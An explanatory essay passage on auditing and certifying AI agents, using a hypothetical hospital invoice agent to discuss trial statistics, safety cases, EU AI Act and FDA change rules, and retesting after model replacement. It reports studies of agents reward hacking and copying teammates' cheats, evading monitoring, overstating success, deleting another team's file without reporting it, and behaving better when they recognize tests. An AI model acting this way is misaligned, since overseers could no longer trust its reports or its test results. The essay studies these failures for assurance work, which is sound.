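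The scheme is still gaining support from established firms. KPMG has had one of its own agents certified and lists the coding tool Cursor and the legal software company Harvey among other holders. In October 2026 the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) joined AIUC in offering a review that combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an older report on how a service company protects its customers' data. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the partners call the combined review the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. Buyers can reasonably ask about business risk, but it is not the same as alignment.

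### Public standards in Europe and the United States

In 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the main European standards bodies, to write standards for the AI Act. The standards were due in August 2025 but slipped to 2026, Euronews (2025) reported. In October 2025 the two bodies adopted measures to speed up the work. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards ready in the last quarter of 2026. Several members of the technical committee warned that the shortcut could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS.

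After a standard is published, the Commission must check it against the Act, and only a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal gives a product the legal presumption of conformity, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Meanwhile, the EU has postponed the duties that the standards are meant to support. They now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from December 2, 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2, 2028.

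Finished standards would help with parts of the problem, since they could specify how to measure an agent's error rate or how quickly a clerk must be able to stop it. But a provider can meet all of the Act's rules for high-risk systems without any evidence about the model's goals.

In the United States, NIST started later and has chosen a looser approach. Under its *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, launched through CAISI in early 2026, industry leads the writing of standards while the agency hosts technical meetings and looks for gaps. The first consultations closed in March and April 2026. They covered how to secure agents, how to identify them and what keeps organizations, including those in finance, from adopting AI, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Good answers would help the hospital group, whose payment system has to identify which agent is requesting money and on whose behalf, although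 a correctly identified agent could still invent a purchase order.

Standards exist for running an AI company and for testing some of an agent's behavior, and others are being developed for security and oversight, but an assessor could not use any of them to certify alignment.

### What 5,000 clean trials allow

Suppose an assessor tests one behavior instead of alignment as a whole, such as whether the invoice agent ever pays without a genuine purchase order. The assessor runs 5,000 independent trials and sees no failures. By the 3/*n* rule, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is 3/5,000, or 0.06 percent. For a hospital group that processes 20,000 invoices a year, the agent could therefore still make up to 12 bad payments a year.

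Lowering the bound to ten in a million would take 300,000 trials without a failure. A computer can run that many, but finding 300,000 different and realistic invoices is harder.

One failure in the 5,000 trials would raise the bound to about 4.7/*n*, or 950 in a million. If the software firm then fixed the fault and the agent passed the same 5,000 trials, the bound would not fall back to 600, because the engineers would have adjusted the agent to those particular invoices. The assessor would need to test the agent on 5,000 new invoices.

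Even these figures assume that the trials resemble the agent's real work and that the agent treats them as real. The same clean result can mean much less:

| How the 5,000 clean trials came about | Bad payments they still allow per million invoices |
|---|---|
| The assessor drew 5,000 invoices at random from real work | 600 |
| The assessor ran 50 invoices 100 times each, and the agent always handles a given invoice the same way | About 60,000 |
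| The model recognized 90 percent of the trials as tests and behaved well in those | 6,000 |
| The purchase-order database worked throughout | About 600, plus every invoice that arrives during an outage |

The last row is the most likely to mislead a careful assessor. Suppose database outages affect 2,000 invoices in every million, and the agent invents an order each time. Five thousand trials with a working database would not reveal this failure, and the true number of bad payments would be more than three times the supposed maximum.

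An assessor can learn more from fewer trials by staging rare and dangerous situations than by adding ordinary invoices. If the agent passes 300 trials during staged outages, its failure rate in outages is probably below 1 percent, so outages would cause at most 20 bad payments per million invoices. This method works only for situations the assessor thinks of, and only if the model does not recognize the staging.

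An assessor could easily overlook how an agent behaves around other agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents to see whether agents learn from each other to cheat, meaning to pass an automated check without doing the task properly. Agents that rarely cheated alone mostly did so after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94 percent cheated when they saw that the cheat had been accepted. Most copied it even when it was labeled "rejected". In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

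A certificate based on tests of the invoice agent alone might therefore not hold once the hospital group connects that agent to a purchasing agent and lets the two share a record of their work. The 3/*n* rule would not apply either, because it requires independent trials, and copied failures occur in batches.

Logs of real work avoid the problem of artificial situations. Transluce studied 8,600 real sessions of coding agents. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports severe cases of evading monitoring and of overstating success, each in around 2 percent of the sessions. In one session, an agent said it had converted a set of tests, but it had deleted one it could not convert.

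These rates depend on what the reviewer spots, so an agent that got better at hiding its cheating would look more honest. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, uses an AI monitor to look for cheating in its own evaluations and treats the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. NIST gives a similar warning about its tool for reading agents' transcripts.

### Gray Swan's ranking

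In early December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its own safety tests. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that its cheating test puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeats every variant five times. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

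The results cover 20 models and vary widely. On Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), reports rates of 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

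A software firm choosing a model for its invoice agent should find this useful. The same company ran the same test on every model, which the labs' separate system cards don't offer, and it keeps the questions private so that labs cannot train on them. A gap between 0.8 and 62.8 percent is far too wide to be due to chance. Cheating also seems relevant to alignment more broadly. InternetUA mentions August 2026 research by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

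However, the tracker has no pass mark, and setting one would be hard because the scenarios give the agent a chance to cheat, and nobody knows how often an invoice agent gets such a chance at work. If one invoice in 10,000 offers one, a model that cheats 4.1 percent of the time would cheat about four times in a million invoices. If one in 100 does, it would cheat about 410 times. The hospital group might accept four and would probably refuse 410, though the model's score is the same in both cases.

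Gray Swan's test also has only 25 scenarios. Even if they were a random sample of all the situations that tempt an agent to cheat, a model that never cheated in them could still cheat in up to about 11 percent of such situations, at 95 percent confidence. A pass mark would give labs a strong reason to train their models to do well on tests that look like Gray Swan's. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra, the model with the best score, was more likely than its predecessor to show signs of recognizing a test.

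### Safety cases

Some industries ask for a safety case when no single test can show whether a system is safe enough. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Britain has required one for offshore oil and gas installations since the 1990s, following a 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform that killed 167 people. The operator argues for a specific claim, and the assessor looks for reasons it might be false.

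A safety case for the invoice agent could begin with the claim that, at this hospital group, fewer than ten in a million invoices will lead to a payment without a genuine purchase order. The software firm might argue as follows:

1. In 5,000 trials on the hospital's own invoices, the agent never tried to make such a payment, so it will probably try at most 600 times in a million.
2. The payment system looks up every order number for itself and blocks 99 percent of payments that have no genuine order.
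3. At most six bad payments in a million will therefore get through.

A good assessor would challenge the third step, because multiplying the two rates is valid only if the agent and the payment system fail independently. They may well fail together. The agent is most likely to invent an order when the purchase-order database is down, which is also when the payment system cannot look the order up. If the payment system lets payments through when it cannot check them, all 2,000 invoices that arrive during outages could be paid.

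The software firm could answer by making the payment system refuse every payment until the database is back. The assessor might then ask whether the agent can email the purchasing department and get it to create a genuine order for a false invoice. With each exchange, the firm either improves the system or narrows its claim. The hospital group can use the final statement because it knows what the firm claimed, what evidence supports the claim and how the assessor tried to refute it.

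The argument works because the payment system sits outside the model and provides most of the protection, so it would hold fairly well even if the model were misaligned. A developer claiming that a model would never deceive its overseers would have no such barrier and would have to rely on tests, training records and monitoring, which cannot yet establish the claim. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports already resemble this process.

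A developer that writes the case also influences what the assessor examines. Investigators of the kind Cotra wants would need a contract that also lets them ask about things the case does not cover.

Safety cases can also become mere paperwork. In 2006 a Nimrod patrol aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Engineers had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, published in 2009, found that the safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with more than thirty years of service must be safe. The independent adviser had failed to challenge them. A hospital group whose agent has paid invoices for three years without a complaint could easily assume the same about it.

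## Who must check again when the model or its use changes?

An invoice agent that has run for three years without problems may be very different from the one an assessor tested. Since then, the lab may have replaced the model more than once, the software firm may have given the agent an email account, and the hospital group may have raised the payment limit or started using the agent for staff expenses. Any of these changes can make the earlier test result irrelevant, and three different organizations control them. Inspectors can visit a lamp factory a few times a year to check that new lamps still match the approved one, but an agent can change from one invoice to the next.

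An agent's behavior can also change without an update. Nannini and colleagues describe agents that build up memory across sessions, or combine their tools in ways the provider never planned. Suppose the invoice agent remembers that the clerks have approved every query about one distributor, and stops sending them that distributor's invoices. It now behaves differently than it did on the day of the test, with the same model, tools and permissions.

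### What counts as a substantial modification

Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system that undergoes a "substantial modification" counts as a new system and needs a new conformity assessment. Article 3(23) defines such a modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk rules or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it. A drastic change can therefore be exempt if the provider planned for it in the initial assessment.

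Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, applies the definition to a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The personnel department later uses it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyzes candidates' videos. Schnurr considers this combination of changes likely to be substantial. Other changes are harder to classify, such as the department retraining the software on the past year's applications, or the vendor replacing the underlying model with a newer one that has noticeably different accuracy. Whether these are substantial depends heavily on what the provider wrote in the original assessment.

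Providers therefore have a reason to describe planned changes broadly. If the documents say that an agent may run on any later model from the same lab, the provider can argue that it foresaw every replacement. Schnurr notes that when a system keeps learning after sale, even planned changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. But most providers of stand-alone systems assess themselves, so the same company sets the limits and later decides whether a change exceeded them.

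Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, draws a test from the philosophy of artifacts: an updated system is still the same system if it has the same function and requirements and meets those requirements to the same degree. Ferrario's example is software that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak brings in many older patients, the provider retrains the model overnight for about a month, adds rules to reduce differences between age groups and makes the software explain its decisions. The hospital's engineers also make changes. Accuracy holds steady and the provider insists that the system is the same, but doctors can no longer use the explanations with patients' families. By Ferrario's test, it is a new system unless the provider had planned these changes from the start.

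The example is a good warning against relying on accuracy alone, but the test, taken literally, would count every improved system as a new one. Ferrario also combines the requirements into a single score, so an agent that read invoices better but invented more purchase orders could keep the same score. An assessor would do better to set a separate limit for each kind of failure.

Nannini and colleagues would not count an agent's planned adaptation as a modification, for example when it chooses among tools that the provider has tested and documented. An agent that updates its model's weights from its daily work may need to be reassessed. Drift without any update is the hardest case because the provider may not notice it. Nannini and colleagues argued in April 2026 that a high-risk agent whose drift nobody can trace cannot meet the Act's requirements. Providers have until December 2027, when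 those requirements take effect, to build the necessary records.

### How a user becomes the provider

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* gives the official text as amended in July 2026. A deployer, an agent builder or anyone else becomes the provider of a high-risk system by doing one of three things:

- putting its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- substantially modifying such a system, if it remains high-risk
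- changing the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

The invoice agent is not high-risk as long as it only matches and pays invoices, so neither a new model nor a higher payment limit triggers these rules. But if the hospital group also uses it to decide which patients may pay their bills in installments, that use is high-risk because it involves judging people's creditworthiness. The hospital group then becomes the provider and has to arrange a conformity assessment of software it did not write.

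The software firm must then give the hospital group technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and provide targeted access for testing. It has no such duty if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its agent into a high-risk system. This exception is fair to a firm that never meant its product for such uses, but it also gives every supplier a reason to put that prohibition in its contracts. The hospital group could then have a provider's duties but little of the information it needs to fulfill them.

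Staff can also turn their employer into a provider without anyone deciding to. Schnurr describes employees who use a general-purpose assistant to summarize job applications and then to compare the candidates. It is unclear at what point their employer becomes a provider. An agent might even take on a high-risk task by itself as a step toward a broader goal. Schnurr considers Article 25 poorly suited to that case because it is based on the assumption that somebody chose the purpose.

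### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

American device law covers planned changes in more detail. Since December 2022, it has allowed a maker to submit a "predetermined change control plan" to the FDA together with the device. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can carry out the changes in it without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan for an AI device should contain, and the FDA's August 2025 version keeps the same three parts:

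1. The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the maker expects from it.
2. The modification protocol sets out how the maker will develop, test and release each change, and what results the change must achieve.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will reduce the risks.

Suppose a company sells software that finds fractures in X-ray images and wants to retrain it for newer X-ray machines. The protocol might call for 2,000 test images from hospitals that supplied no training data, and a detection rate of at least 95 percent overall and 93 percent in every age group. If the retrained software reaches 96 percent overall but only 91 percent among children, the company cannot release it under the plan. It also cannot lower the minimum after seeing the result, because the FDA has already approved it.

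The FDA keeps plans narrow. A planned change must be specific and testable and must keep the device within its intended use, according to Greenlight Guru's *FDA's Predetermined Change Control Plan*. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) reports that a separate draft for all devices recommends a table linking each change to its tests. FDA Law Blog's *Indeterminate Change* says the draft also advises makers to limit the number of changes. Even for devices, which changes are suitable is open to dispute. *Indeterminate Change* questions one of the FDA's examples of an unsuitable change, which involves hospital arrhythmia alarms, because the change did not seem to create a new risk.

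The law also guards against gradual drift. If a maker claims its new device is equivalent to one with a change plan, it must compare the new device with the version the FDA authorized before any changes were made under the plan.

The AI Act also exempts planned changes from a new check. However, the FDA reviews the plan before the device goes on sale, while under the AI Act's internal control procedure the provider approves its own plan.

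### A change plan for the invoice agent

The software firm could write such a plan for replacing the model. The plan would have to list the models covered, such as later versions from the same lab running with the same tools and permissions. It would also list the tests, such as 5,000 invoices that the firm has never used, 300 staged database outages and a set of invoices with hidden instructions. Each test would need its own limit. The plan would also specify how long the old model stays available and who can order a return to it.

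The number of tests matters less than the risk that remains after a model passes them. If passing requires 300 staged outages with no invented purchase orders, a model that invents one in 2 percent of outages has a 0.2 percent chance of passing. A model that does so in 0.5 percent of outages has a 22 percent chance. The hospital group should decide which of those failure rates it can accept before anyone chooses the number of tests.

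A plan would not cover some behavior. The X-ray company knows what it changed in its own software, but the software firm receives a model that another company trained, and it may learn little about the training. A retrained fracture detector still only marks images, whereas a more capable model might get around a rule in a way that nobody has thought of, and the firm cannot set a limit for that.

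Evaluation awareness can also make the same test result weaker evidence for a new model than for the old one. Suppose the old model recognized half of its trials as tests, the new one recognizes 90 percent, and both pass the same 5,000 trials. By the earlier formula, the result allows up to 1,200 bad payments per million invoices from the old model and 6,000 from the new one, so the new model has met the limit on evidence five times weaker. A plan can reasonably cover reading errors and response times, but a claim about alignment needs a fresh examination of each new model.

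### Audit findings that expire

Brundage and colleagues propose that a material change automatically downgrade a certificate, which can work only if the certificate defines a material change. They want each certificate to name the model's version, its safety settings and how customers access it, and to specify which changes require another evaluation. The company would warn auditors of coming changes.

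One proposal matches the frequency of checks to the speed of change. Auditors would examine a lab's governance and safety culture once or twice a year. A training run, a release or a serious incident would trigger its own review. Software would continuously monitor whatever changes fastest, including the model's responses and settings, and raise an alert when they departed from the certified limits. Aviation already works partly this way, since a company that no longer meets the requirements must apply to amend its approval.

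Brundage and colleagues acknowledge there is no consensus yet on how large a change should trigger recertification. A strict trigger could make certificates useless. If the lab updated its model every six weeks and each review took three weeks, the agent's certificate would be under review half the time, and buyers would probably learn to ignore the warning. A loose trigger lets small changes accumulate. Ten updates that each raised the rate of bad payments by a fifth would multiply it by about six. Schnurr suggests checking periodically whether a series of minor updates has added up to a substantial modification. This would catch the accumulated change but add compliance work.

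### The lab replaces the model beneath the agent

Suppose the lab replaces the model one Monday, while the agent's instructions, tools and permissions stay the same.

| Earlier claim | After the replacement | Who must check |
|---|---|---|
| The payment system blocks transfers above €10,000 | Survives | Hospital group confirms the setting |
| The software firm has sound procedures | Survives if the firm followed them for this change | The firm's certifier, at the next audit |
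| The agent attempts at most 600 bad payments per million invoices | Lapses | Software firm, on fresh invoices |
| The agent ignores instructions hidden in invoices | Lapses | Software firm or an outside tester |
| The model showed no sign of deceiving users in tests | Lapses | The lab and its outside assessors |

The payment limit still holds when the model changes because it is outside the model, but the agent's safety case is weaker. Without the bound of 600 bad attempts per million, the bound on bad payments rises from six per million to 10,000, because the hospital group has to allow for an agent that makes a bad attempt every time and a payment system that misses 1 percent of them. Even the 1 percent is now doubtful, because it may reflect the kinds of mistakes the old model made. For example, if the payment system misses reused order numbers, a new model that reuses them more often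 will get more bad payments through.

The lab knows when it has changed the model. The software firm knows if the lab tells it or if their contract fixes a named version. The hospital group may see no sign of the change. Schnurr points out that providers commonly test a new version on some randomly chosen users, so the group's invoices might go to two versions of the model in the same week. The group could run a few hundred old invoices every night and check for a sudden shift in the answers, but answers also vary by chance. Nannini and colleagues recommend that providers save regular snapshots of an agent's tools, memory and rules, so they can replay a case and distinguish drift from ordinary variation.

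The software firm should do most of the retesting, since it chose the model and can share the results with all its customers. The hospital group then needs to repeat only the tests that depend on its own invoices, limits and staff. If the agent were high-risk, the firm would also have to decide whether the new model was a substantial modification. If the lab had made the switch without telling the firm, Article 25 could arguably make the lab the provider, because it covers any third party that substantially modifies a system. Schnurr treats the relation between model updates and the systems built on those models as an open question.

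The law covers only part of the notification. Heaton (2026) explains in *The AI Act questions you can now ask your supplier* that providers of general-purpose models must document certain information and supply it to authorities or downstream providers. That should help the software firm, but it does not guarantee that anyone will inform the hospital group. The law also leaves a gap if the firm trains the model further on invoices. According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), neither the Act nor the Commission's guidelines specify who is responsible for compliance when such a change is too small to create a new model.

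For high-risk systems, Article 25 requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on information and technical access. That rule doesn't cover the invoice agent, so the contracts have to cover these matters instead. The lab should warn the software firm before the switch, and the firm should tell the hospital group and the certifier. The certifier can then mark the certificate as under review where any buyer can see it. Brundage and colleagues suggest a public tracker of audit conclusions for frontier labs, and a similar one for agents would let suppliers and patients look up the change too.

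### Freezing versions or monitoring them

The hospital group could avoid much of this if the provider froze the agent at the tested version until someone had tested a new one. Nannini and colleagues' concern about untraceable drift supports freezing, because an agent with a fixed model, tools and memory has fewer ways to drift.

Schnurr, by contrast, would generally keep routine updates outside the rules on substantial modification and rely on monitoring after sale. Schnurr's reason is that companies build and maintain AI through frequent updates, and a provider that fears a new assessment each time may put off improvements. The paper's series received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from fewer reassessments. The argument is still a good one, because a model that isn't updated stays vulnerable if fraudsters find a new way to hide instructions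 in invoices.

A system's surroundings can also change while the system itself stays frozen. In Ferrario's example, the outbreak changed the patients before anyone changed the software. Schnurr describes a hospital where an update makes the software that estimates surgical risk more accurate for elderly patients. A separate alarm system on the wards sets its thresholds from those estimates and may now work worse, although nobody has changed it.

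But a single deployer monitoring alone is slow to find rare failures. Suppose the new model makes one bad payment in every 1,000 invoices, and clerks check a random 5 percent of the hospital group's 20,000 invoices a year. They check about 83 a month, so they have an 8 percent chance of finding a bad payment in the first month. If fifty groups of the same size pooled their checks, they would have a 98 percent chance.

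An overlap period would combine the two approaches. The lab would keep the old version available while the agent ran on both models, and the payment system would carry out only the old model's decisions. The new model would process real invoices, with few clues that its payments were not going out. The hospital group handles 5,000 invoices in three months, enough to restore the limit of 600 bad payments per million if the new model makes none. Fifty customers together would process that many in about two days. Database outages might not occur during the overlap, so the software firm would still have to stage them.
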